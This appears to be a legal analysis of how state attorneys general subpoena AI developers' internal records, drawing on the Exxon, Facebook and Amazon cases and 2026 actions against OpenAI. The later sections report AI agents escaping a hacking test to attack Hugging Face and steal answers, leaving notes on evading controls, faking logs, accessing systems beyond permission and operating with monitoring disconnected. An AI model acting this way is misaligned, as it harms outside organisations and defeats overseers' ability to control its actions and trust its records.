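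xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court recognized that trade secrets can be property. xAI argues that the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret, so forcing a company to publish one takes it outright. Its fallback argument relies on a balancing test that considers the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. xAI began developing its data methods in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and says it expected the law to protect them.

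Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts the first argument and knows of nobody who has won such a claim over trade secrets. A developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. Hattingh also questions whether xAI could reasonably have expected a new industry to stay unregulated. Both points seem right for a short summary but would be weaker if California demanded much more detail.

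Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026 to block California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer that wants to protect records from a subpoena should identify its secrets specifically.

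xAI also argued that the law was too vague and compelled it to speak. Bernal thought it had a "distinct possibility" of winning on speech, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), but that was not enough for an injunction. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026 and had not ruled by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. The trial court has paused the case in the meantime, and developers must still publish their summaries.

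Even a complete victory for xAI would not necessarily protect a developer from an investigative subpoena. Posting a trade secret on a website destroys it, but the secret can survive disclosure to an investigator who keeps it confidential. xAI complains that the law gives it no way to mark information as confidential, but a company can negotiate one with an attorney general. The speech argument is also weaker against a subpoena. PPC Land notes that Bernal distinguished between making a company communicate with the public and making it report to the government, and a developer that gives its logs to Bonta is doing only the latter.

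A subpoena can demand much more detail than the training-data law. The law requires a developer to disclose whether it cleaned its data and why, while a subpoena might demand the cleaning code itself. A leak from an investigation could therefore do more damage than a published summary, so the limits on who can see the records are very important.

The appeal could still affect investigations indirectly. Sokhansanj points out that a takings challenge to SB 53 is harder because the law lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, including their safety frameworks. But if the Ninth Circuit adopted a broad rule against compelled disclosure, developers could use it to challenge the publication requirement too. If some then stopped publishing, attorneys general would have fewer specific promises to check against internal records.

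## Earlier court fights over companies' internal records

Both offices have used their general powers to find out what large companies were doing internally. New York spent almost three years getting records from ExxonMobil about how it planned for the cost of carbon emissions. California went to court to get Facebook's records on privacy and Amazon's records on COVID-19 in its warehouses. Exxon and Facebook had made public claims that could be checked against their internal records, and AI developers often make such claims too. The Amazon investigations were about working conditions, so they are harder to apply to AI.

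### Exxon's carbon costs

New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, subpoenaed Exxon on November 4, 2015. The New York Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Compel Compliance* (2016) explains that he was investigating whether Exxon had misled investors and the public about how climate change would affect its business. The office relied on section 63(12), the Martin Act and section 349.

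In a 2014 report, Exxon assured investors that it accounted for future limits on emissions by using a "proxy cost of carbon", an assumed price for each ton emitted. Outsiders could not tell whether the company's planners used it. Schneiderman therefore demanded records of how Exxon valued its oil and gas reserves, decided whether to write down their value, and calculated and applied the proxy cost.

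According to the office, Exxon accepted in state court that the subpoena was valid. Exxon handed over some documents but disputed whose files to search, which search terms to use and when it would finish. In June 2016 the office asked for the accounting and climate records first, then waited eleven weeks without learning whether Exxon would produce them. The office also noticed that employees had referred to the proxy cost in words that Exxon's search terms might miss. Searches could easily miss records in the same way at a developer whose engineers know an unreleased model only by a code name.

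Schneiderman asked a court to compel production on November 14, 2016, just over a year after the subpoena. By then Exxon was asking a federal court in Texas to block the subpoena on constitutional grounds. That case moved to New York, where a federal judge dismissed it in March 2018.

The state judge, Justice Barry Ostrager, said he would deny the motion to compel, but that if the two sides could not agree, he would set a deadline and, if necessary, settle the search terms. *People v. PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP*, a page in Climate Case Chart's database of climate lawsuits, lists what followed. In March 2017 the office complained that Exxon had produced only 700 documents associated with members of its management committee. It had also learned that Rex Tillerson, the former chief executive, used a second email account named "Wayne Tracker". Exxon admitted that its automatic system for preserving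 emails had not covered this account, and that documents from some periods were no longer available. Ostrager ordered the company to explain what it might have lost.

A developer could make this mistake on a larger scale. AI agents often run under accounts that don't belong to any employee, so an instruction to preserve the files of 50 listed engineers might miss the agents' records entirely.

In August 2016, the office also subpoenaed records from Exxon's accounting firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers. Exxon objected that Texas law protects communications between accountants and their clients. Ostrager ordered the firm to comply that October because New York has no such privilege, and Exxon's last attempt to appeal failed in September 2017. An attorney general investigating a developer could similarly subpoena the cloud provider that hosts its agents or an outside group that tested its models.

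In May 2017 Schneiderman served ten more subpoenas, nine of them for testimony. Exxon moved to quash, arguing that he had no factual basis for demanding more records, that he wanted it to compile spreadsheets that did not exist, and that federal regulation barred parts of the inquiry. Ostrager let the office take testimony and send written questions, even though section 63(12) does not mention written questions. But he did not require Exxon to respond to the second round of document requests.

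The office returned to court in June 2018 to seek the cash flow spreadsheets for 26 major projects and assets. On August 29, Ostrager ordered Exxon to produce 14 spreadsheets that were easy to provide, but not the 12 others that Exxon said would take extensive work. A judge might likewise order a developer to produce agent logs that it can export in an afternoon, but not logs that engineers would have to rebuild from backups. Ostrager also told the office that the investigation "cannot go on interminably" and that the office had to decide whether to sue.

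### Why New York lost the Exxon trial

The New York Attorney General's office sued Exxon on October 24, 2018. It alleged that Exxon had told investors it assumed a carbon cost of up to $60 a ton in wealthy countries by 2030, while its internal planning guidance used $40 until 2014. In a July 2018 brief, the office had also accused Exxon of sometimes counting only the carbon costs that governments had already imposed, instead of the costs it "touted to investors" (New York Attorney General, 2018).

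Ostrager ruled for Exxon on December 10, 2019, after a 12-day trial. The office had Exxon's internal figures, which differed from the public ones, but Ostrager accepted that they served different purposes. Exxon used the public proxy cost to forecast global energy demand, and a separate figure to estimate what emissions would cost a particular project. The office did not have to prove intent, but Ostrager found that it had not proved that Exxon's statements would have misled a reasonable investor about anything important. No investor testified to having been misled.

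An AI developer could easily have a similar defense. Suppose it promises in its safety framework to put extra controls on any model that completes more than 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and an attorney general finds an internal memo that uses 35 percent. The two figures may be consistent if the 20 percent limit governs access to the model and the memo is about how often to repeat the test. To tell whether the developer broke its promise, an investigator would still have to ask the engineers what each number was for.

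The attorney general would also want to show that someone cared about the promise. A bank that chose the developer because of its safety framework would be a useful witness. This evidence would matter less under SB 53's ban on false statements, which applies even if no customer saw the statement.

Exxon's defense relied on the same kind of internal records that it had been slow to produce. A company with a good explanation for its records may therefore do better to produce them before the state has spent three years building a case around them.

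### Facebook's executives and their emails

California began investigating Facebook in 2018, after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on up to 87 million users. Attorney General Xavier Becerra wanted to know whether Facebook had deceived users and misrepresented its privacy practices, according to KVPR (2019), a California public radio station. He served a second subpoena, with written questions, on June 17, 2019.

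Less than five months later, on November 6, Becerra petitioned the superior court in San Francisco to enforce it. According to Security Magazine's *State of Calif. Investigating Facebook for Privacy Practices*, he complained that Facebook had given inadequate answers and had not searched its senior executives' communications. He particularly wanted the emails of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer. Facebook replied that it had been cooperating, according to *Facebook is refusing to hand over Mark Zuckerberg's emails* (Schwartz, 2019). Until the petition, California had not acknowledged its investigation of the company.

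The two sides then negotiated an agreement that ended the court case on August 18, 2020 (Swift, 2020, *Facebook hit with additional subpoena in California privacy probe*). Facebook had produced thousands of documents, made witnesses available and answered the outstanding questions. Judge Ethan Schulman dismissed the petition without prejudice, so Becerra could file again. Becerra had already served a third subpoena in February 2020.

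Becerra got access to records and witnesses that Facebook had refused him, 14 months after the June subpoena and nine months after going to court. The case ended by agreement, so the petition seems to have served mainly to pressure Facebook to negotiate. This was quick compared with the Exxon dispute, but it produced no ruling on when a technology company must search its executives' messages. A developer that receives a subpoena for its chief executive's messages about an escaped agent can therefore still dispute whether it must search them.

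Becerra's successor, Rob Bonta, obtained a judgment against Facebook's parent company, Meta, on March 3, 2026. PPC Land's *California court signs $50M Meta privacy injunction over Facebook data controls* reports that Meta agreed to pay $50 million without admitting liability. A deputy attorney general who worked on the case linked it to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so the judgment probably ended the same investigation, almost seven years after the 2019 subpoena.

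The judgment also gives the state some continuing access to internal records. Twice a year for three years, Meta must report to its directors on how it has investigated and punished app developers who misuse data, and the attorney general can ask for each report. A settlement with an AI developer could require similar reports on how often its agents had tampered with their logs or escaped. The attorney general could get these reports without a new statute if the case were strong enough to make the developer settle.

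### Amazon's COVID-19 records

California's dispute with Amazon began with months of informal questions about how the company was protecting warehouse workers from COVID-19. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Petitions Court to Compel Amazon to Comply* (2020) states that the office served subpoenas on August 19, 2020, for details of sick leave and cleaning procedures and for raw data on infections and deaths at Amazon's facilities in the state.

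Less than four months later, on December 14, Becerra went to court in Sacramento because he considered Amazon's responses inadequate. Amazon said it was "puzzled" by his "sudden rush to court", according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Court Help With Investigation of Amazon Coronavirus Policies* (2020). That objection was to his timing rather than his authority over the subject.

Bonta announced a settlement on November 15, 2021, in which Amazon agreed to pay $500,000 and to tell its warehouse workers the exact number of new cases at their workplaces within a day. The California Attorney General's *Stipulated Final Judgment* (2021) records that Amazon denied breaking the law. It also refers to spreadsheets that Amazon had already given the office, so the state had at least some of the internal data by then, 15 months after the subpoenas. For the next year, Amazon had to send the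 office reports every 60 days, including a spreadsheet for ten facilities that the attorney general chose.

Becerra could investigate how Amazon cleaned its warehouses even if Amazon had made no false promise, because employers owe their workers duties under state law and the workers were in the same building as the hazard. An AI agent that runs experiments on a developer's servers does not usually endanger nearby engineers more than anyone else, so labor law gives an attorney general much less reason to ask about internal AI use. It could still support an investigation if a developer punished an employee for raising a safety concern, but the relevant records would mostly be about that employee's treatment.

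The claim that Amazon settled in California is more relevant to AI. The state alleged a UCL violation based on Labor Code section 6409.6, which required employers to notify workers of COVID-19 cases and report outbreaks to local health agencies. SB 53 similarly requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. The settlement suggests that a company's failure to report an event on its own premises can support a UCL case, although no judge ruled on the claim.

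The governor signed the notification law in September 2020, after Becerra had served his subpoenas, and it took effect in January 2021. An investigation that begins under a general law can therefore end in a claim under a newer, more specific one. New York's attorney general might start investigating a developer in 2026 over statements to customers and find violations of the RAISE Act in 2027, as long as the conduct continued after the act took effect.

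### Amazon's attempt to stop New York

In 2020, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, began investigating Amazon's response to COVID-19 after the company fired two workers at its Staten Island warehouse. She threatened to sue unless Amazon agreed to a list of demands. On February 12, 2021, Amazon sued her first, in federal court in Brooklyn, arguing that federal workplace safety and labor laws left New York no authority over these matters. HarrisMartin's *Amazon Sues N.Y. Attorney General Over COVID-19 Safety Demands* (2021) quotes Amazon's complaint that her office "lacks the legal authority it purports to wield".

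James sued Amazon in state court four days later, under section 63(12) and the state's labor law. She alleged that Amazon had not taken reasonable precautions against the virus and had retaliated against workers who complained.

Brian Cogan, the federal judge in Brooklyn, dismissed Amazon's suit that August. His *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2021) applied *Younger* abstention, a rule that keeps federal courts from interfering with certain state proceedings. He reasoned that the rule applied even though Amazon had sued first, because James was suing to punish wrongdoing after an investigation and Amazon could make its federal arguments in state court.

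A federal judge would have less reason to abstain if an attorney general had only petitioned to enforce a subpoena, because such a petition does not punish anyone. James had filed a full lawsuit, which requires enough evidence to support it.

In *People v Amazon.com* (2022), New York's Appellate Division, First Department, then accepted Amazon's argument and dismissed James's whole case. It held that federal labor law overrode the retaliation claims because the workers had been protesting together about their conditions. It also held that the claim about safety measures was moot because the state had since withdrawn its COVID-19 guidance.

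James might have the same problem if a developer fired a group of engineers for protesting about their own working conditions. It is less clear that federal labor law would apply if they were protesting about a danger to the public. The other ground for dismissal is more worrying for AI investigations, because a case about how a developer tests its models could also become outdated during litigation. A claim for penalties over past conduct would be less likely to become outdated than a request for an order about future tests.

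### How long a company can hold out

Three of these disputes have clear enough dates to compare. All periods run from the subpoena in the second column.

| | Subpoena | State asked a court to enforce it | Internal records | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon, New York | November 2015 | After 12 months | Partial production from early on; last order for spreadsheets after 34 months | State lost at trial after 49 months |
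| Facebook, California | June 2019 | After 5 months | Agreed production complete after 14 months | $50 million judgment after about 80 months |
| Amazon, California | August 2020 | After 4 months | Key data produced within 15 months | $500,000 settlement after 15 months |

On this evidence, a determined developer could probably delay handing over most of the important records by 12 to 18 months, and the most disputed ones by about three years. New York needed 17 months to win its order against Lab Worq, a much smaller company, which also fits this estimate. A constitutional claim in federal court, like First Choice's, could add to the delay.

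Exxon, Facebook and Amazon are a small sample of large companies, and they are not typical. Companies that comply quietly leave no court record, so the average delay across all subpoenas must be shorter. The attorneys general also caused some of the delay. Schneiderman waited a year before asking a judge to enforce the Exxon subpoena, while Becerra waited less than five months with both Facebook and Amazon. An attorney general who asked an AI developer for only one month of logs, and petitioned as soon as it missed the deadline, could get the records sooner than in any of these cases.

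Delay also reduces the time left to sue. California's attorney general generally has four years to sue under the UCL, unless the company agrees to pause that period. If a developer's false claim about monitoring came to light two years after it was made, an 18-month fight over the logs would leave the office about six months to read them and file a complaint.

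## The 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI

States served at least four investigative subpoenas on OpenAI in 2026. New York's, in June, was mainly about how ChatGPT affects its users. Alabama, California and Delaware served theirs after July, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. No court appears to have ruled on any of them by early December, so it is not yet known how much of the requested information a judge would order OpenAI to hand over.

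### New York's questions about ChatGPT

OpenAI received the June subpoena on the 12th, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. New York Attorney General Letitia James led a coalition of 42 states, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) mentions only "several states" and reports that OpenAI said it would respond. Attorneys general have no joint subpoena power, so each relies on their own state's law. In a coalition, a few offices usually negotiate with the company and share what they get. James most likely used section 63(12), section 349 or both.

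*OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of subjects. The list includes advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health and other personal data, the treatment of minors and seniors, and sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them). It also includes "deep learning models" and "company policies".

Internal records could matter a lot to such an investigation. For example, if OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT after its staff found in testing that it often encouraged users' delusions, the test results would be strong evidence of what the company knew. James could demand them in an ordinary consumer case.

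Read literally, the last two subjects on the list could reach further. Almost everything OpenAI builds is a deep learning model, including agents that customers never use. But New York courts require a factual basis for a subpoena, and evidence that a chatbot harmed its users is a poor reason to demand the logs of a hacking test. A judge would probably read both phrases in light of the rest of the investigation.

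A subpoena can also miss important records because the office does not yet know to ask for them. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity by its agents in May, so it probably had some of the alerts when James's subpoena arrived, but she had no reason to request them then. She now has a strong reason to do so, since Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City and section 349 covers injury to a business. She would do better to serve a new subpoena about the attack than to interpret the ChatGPT subpoena broadly enough to cover it.

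### The Hugging Face attack and the August letter

In July, hundreds of AI agents escaped an OpenAI test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days to steal the test's answers. One of the models behind the agents was unreleased. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told the company.

Fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on August 3. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including everything about the unreleased model, the company's internal reviews of the attack, its rules for running tests safely, earlier break-ins by its agents, and staff concerns about safeguards (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Neither Bonta nor James signed the letter.

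A preservation letter does not oblige a company to hand anything over, but it makes deleted evidence much harder to explain. The attorneys general warned OpenAI that a court could penalize it for losing relevant material. The letter probably mattered more for OpenAI than it would have for a company whose records are mostly emails. If OpenAI's systems delete agents' logs after a month or two, some of the July logs could have disappeared before California served its subpoena eight weeks later.

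The letter relies on press reports and on a technical account by Hugging Face, which counted more than 17,000 "attacker actions". The letter also lists earlier warning signs. According to Reuters, one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's controls. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices said staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests running at once.

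Hugging Face's account is specific, and OpenAI had publicly accepted that its models were responsible. This is much stronger evidence than the complaints that failed in *Myerson*, whose dates and number were not given. A New York judge might give limited weight to the claims that Reuters attributed to unnamed sources.

The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. They cannot order this by letter. OpenAI could reply that it needs such tests to find out how dangerous a model is before releasing it. That is a good argument for running the tests, but not for running them in an environment that agents can escape.

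### Alabama's 16 requests

Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall signed the August letter and followed it with a subpoena under his state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced the subpoena on August 24. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* gave OpenAI until September 14 to answer 16 requests, which fall into four groups.

| Subject | Requests | What Alabama wants |
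|---|---|---|
| The attack | 1, 3, 4, 10 | The people involved, the systems affected, how OpenAI found out, and the losses |
| Internal testing | 2, 5, 6, 7, 14, 16 | All documents on the test that led to the attack and its safety measures; all materials on the unreleased model; safety policies for any model evaluation; all advanced hacking tests, past or current |
| Staff complaints | 8, 9 | The name of everyone who raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test, and the related documents |
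| Other incidents | 11, 12, 13, 15 | Other break-ins, other uses of exposed logins, and notes that agents left for later versions |

Six of the requests repeat the August letter almost word for word, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Some also quote OpenAI's blog post about the attack, in which the company disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials on other services. Quoting the post was sensible because OpenAI would struggle to argue that its own wording is unclear. The subpoena refers to the post as it stood on August 6, in case the company edited it later.

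A court would probably enforce the requests about the attack and the test that led to it if Bonta or James had served them. Requests about other incidents would also have a fairly good chance. Request 12 covers every unauthorized intrusion by an OpenAI model and has no start date, but a company would find it awkward to object that there were too many intrusions to list.

The requests about testing in general are easier to challenge. Request 7 demands "all materials" relating to the unreleased model, which, read literally, includes its weights, training data and proposed names. Request 14 covers policies for the safety of any evaluation of any OpenAI model, so it would include policies for testing a chatbot's arithmetic. A California judge might narrow both requests and enforce them. In New York, they would face much the same overbreadth objection as the Airbnb subpoena.

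None of the 16 requests covers what OpenAI told consumers, which is odd for an investigation under a deceptive trade practices law. The August letter had asked OpenAI to preserve materials about its public statements on the attack, but Alabama did not request them. This omission could be a serious weakness in New York under section 63(12), because the Monster decision requires the attorney general's office to identify a possible deception or illegal act. Marshall could answer that Alabama's act also bans unconscionable practices, and that the test records would show whether OpenAI had engaged in one. Bonta would have less trouble in California because the UCL bans unfair practices.

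Request 8 is the most troubling. Marshall signed the August letter insisting that OpenAI protect whistleblowers. Seventeen days later, his office told the company to compile a list of everyone who had ever complained about the safety of a model test. The Next Web also points out this tension. Engineers who complained internally may not want their names in a government file, or on a single list assembled by their employer's lawyers.

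They also had some reason to be nervous about their jobs. OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One of them had been the company's contact for outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees would have noticed them.

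Alabama had a reason to want names, because an engineer who warned about the test environment in May could be its best witness, and its lawyers would need to identify that person to arrange an interview. But they could have asked for the complaints with the names removed, and then for the names of the few people they wanted to question.

Alabama also wants an OpenAI employee to swear that the documents are "authentic, genuine, and what they purport to be", and that nobody has falsified or altered them. This demand is routine for emails, but it is much harder to satisfy for logs that AI agents have partly faked, as METR found OpenAI's agents had done. An honest employee could swear that the company had copied those logs accurately, but not that their contents were true.

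OpenAI said publicly that it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would share a technical report with "relevant government authorities" before publishing its findings. The report could be very useful to investigators, but OpenAI would choose what went into it. Investigators could check it by subpoenaing the underlying records.

### California's subpoena

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* dates his announcement of the subpoena to Thursday, October 1, which puts service on September 30. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the investigation concerns "incidents resulting from the operations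 of OpenAI" and its models, so it extends beyond Hugging Face.

Duball reports that OpenAI disclosed other incidents on the day Bonta served the subpoena. The company had sent notices to 100 outside organizations after its models bypassed their security, possibly disrupted their services or otherwise affected their websites. Reports had also linked OpenAI's models to unauthorized access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

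In his statement, Bonta said developers must ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks "during model testing and development" as well as after release. He asserted about as directly as any attorney general has that general law applies before a model goes on sale. But he described a duty to avoid attacks, which would not apply to a developer whose agents did worrying things entirely on its own servers.

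The California Attorney General most likely relied on his power under section 11181, so OpenAI could not ask a state judge to quash the subpoena and had to object and wait.

Delaware, which shares supervision of OpenAI's nonprofit with California, had also served an investigative subpoena by the start of November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

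### The November lawsuit

Bonta sued under the UCL and public nuisance law on November 16, less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena. Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that California wants penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The office also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure environments. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a phrase that plaintiffs use when they lack direct knowledge.

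Three of the allegations concern the investigation itself:

- OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents.
- It refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.
- It admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

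Boone reported that OpenAI said it had shared information with the office and would continue to do so. Both accounts could be true, since a company can share a few dozen documents and still withhold the ones an investigator most wants.

Seven weeks is also a short time to judge a company's cooperation, although the state refers to more than one subpoena and may have started asking earlier. Facebook took 14 months to finish producing its records. But OpenAI had known since early August that attorneys general would want these records, and it can compile a list of incidents quickly if it has already counted them.

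The figure of 80 would be a significant result for the state, if the complaint reports it fairly. OpenAI's disclosure counted the outside organizations it had notified, not the times it had lost control. One escape could affect several organizations or none. But the number is hard to interpret without the details that OpenAI allegedly withheld. For example, an agent that opened a public web page during an offline test and one that stole a hospital's passwords might both count as a loss of control.

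Those details would also help the state prove a public nuisance, because dozens of escapes would suggest a continuing danger to many people. The complaint already describes some other attacks, including those on databases of widely used code and on foreign government systems that held health information.

OpenAI has a plausible defense to some of the claims about monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and had an AI system checking every agent, a judge would have to decide whether customers would have understood "oversight" to mean human oversight. The state would need the monitoring records to prove that even the automated checks had failed or that someone had turned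 them off.

Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*. OpenAI does not appear to have filed an answer or a motion to dismiss by early December, but a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint.

### Why the outside victim mattered

Alabama and California demanded internal OpenAI records about models the company had not released. They relied on laws that do not mention AI, and OpenAI does not seem to have argued publicly that the states lack authority over internal testing. This is decent evidence that general investigative powers can extend to internal use, though a court could still disagree.

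But both states had substantial public evidence. Hugging Face, an identifiable victim, had published a technical timeline of the attack, and OpenAI had publicly described its testing as safe. Few people outside the company would have known that anything was wrong if the break-in had not happened. Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled people depended on its safety assurances, and without them he would have had to rely on claims of unfairness and nuisance.

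The complaint also alleges that agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Someone worried about losing control of AI may find that more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face. But it harmed no outsider, and an attorney general who had heard only a rumor of it would have struggled to say which general law it violated. California could include it because it fits a pattern that, as far as the public knew, began with Hugging Face.

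Investigating what a model produces for users is much easier at the outset. According to Parameter, Bonta opened an inquiry into xAI earlier in 2026 over sexual images, reportedly including images of women and minors, that people had made with its chatbot Grok. The images were evidence of harm, and investigators could look at them without a subpoena. They might still want xAI's internal records to find out what the company knew, but they did not need the records to discover the problem.

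### What suing gains over a petition to enforce

Bonta could have petitioned the superior court to enforce his subpoena, as his office did with Facebook. He would not have had to prove that OpenAI broke any law to get the records, and he could have decided whether to sue after reading them.

A lawsuit gives California's attorney general discovery, which is in some ways a stronger tool than an investigative subpoena. A plaintiff in California can send document demands and written questions ten days after serving the complaint, and the defendant normally has 30 days to respond, although judges in complex cases often postpone discovery at first. The state's lawyers can also question OpenAI's engineers under oath. Questioning Altman will be harder, because California courts usually protect top executives from testifying until the other side has sought the information from less senior witnesses.

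The penalties for refusing are also more useful. If a defendant defies a discovery order, the judge can hold it in contempt and treat disputed facts as proven. For example, if OpenAI refused an order to produce records of all 80 or so incidents, the judge could treat the state's account of those incidents as true, which might hurt OpenAI far more than a fine.

Suing also makes it easier to reach witnesses in other states. Most states have a simple procedure for honoring discovery subpoenas from another state's courts, so Bonta could question a former OpenAI researcher who had left California. An investigative subpoena that no court had issued would often not qualify.

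OpenAI cannot easily halt this process. California lets many defendants halt discovery by filing an early motion arguing that the suit targets protected speech, and a company sued over its public statements might otherwise file one. But the law exempts enforcement suits that the attorney general brings on behalf of the people of California.

Only a lawsuit can lead to penalties or an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests. If Bonta believes the testing is still dangerous, this is probably the best reason to sue without first arguing about documents for a year. He could ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, but he would need evidence that he is likely to win.

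The main drawback of suing is that the state now has to prove its case. New York lost to Exxon even after collecting internal records for almost three years. Bonta has sued with far fewer records, and OpenAI's files may contain explanations he has not considered. A petition would have let him read those files before committing to a lawsuit.

OpenAI can also use discovery to ask the state to identify each statement it alleges was misleading and who relied on it. It could seek records from the Office of Emergency Services, since a state official told lawmakers that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. The official's statement would not defeat a UCL claim, but OpenAI could use it to argue that California's own AI law treats such incidents as less serious than Bonta does.

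Bonta has also given up control over when a state judge hears OpenAI's objections, because OpenAI can now ask for a protective order at any time. Section 11181 covers lawsuits as well as investigations, so he could try to keep using investigative subpoenas, but OpenAI would object that he was using them to avoid the limits on discovery.

The suit may not help other states much in the short term. Bonta could have shared evidence from an investigation with James, but a protective order in the suit could stop him from sharing OpenAI's records with her. He should therefore ask for an order that allows sharing with other attorneys general. Otherwise, James would have to obtain the same logs herself.
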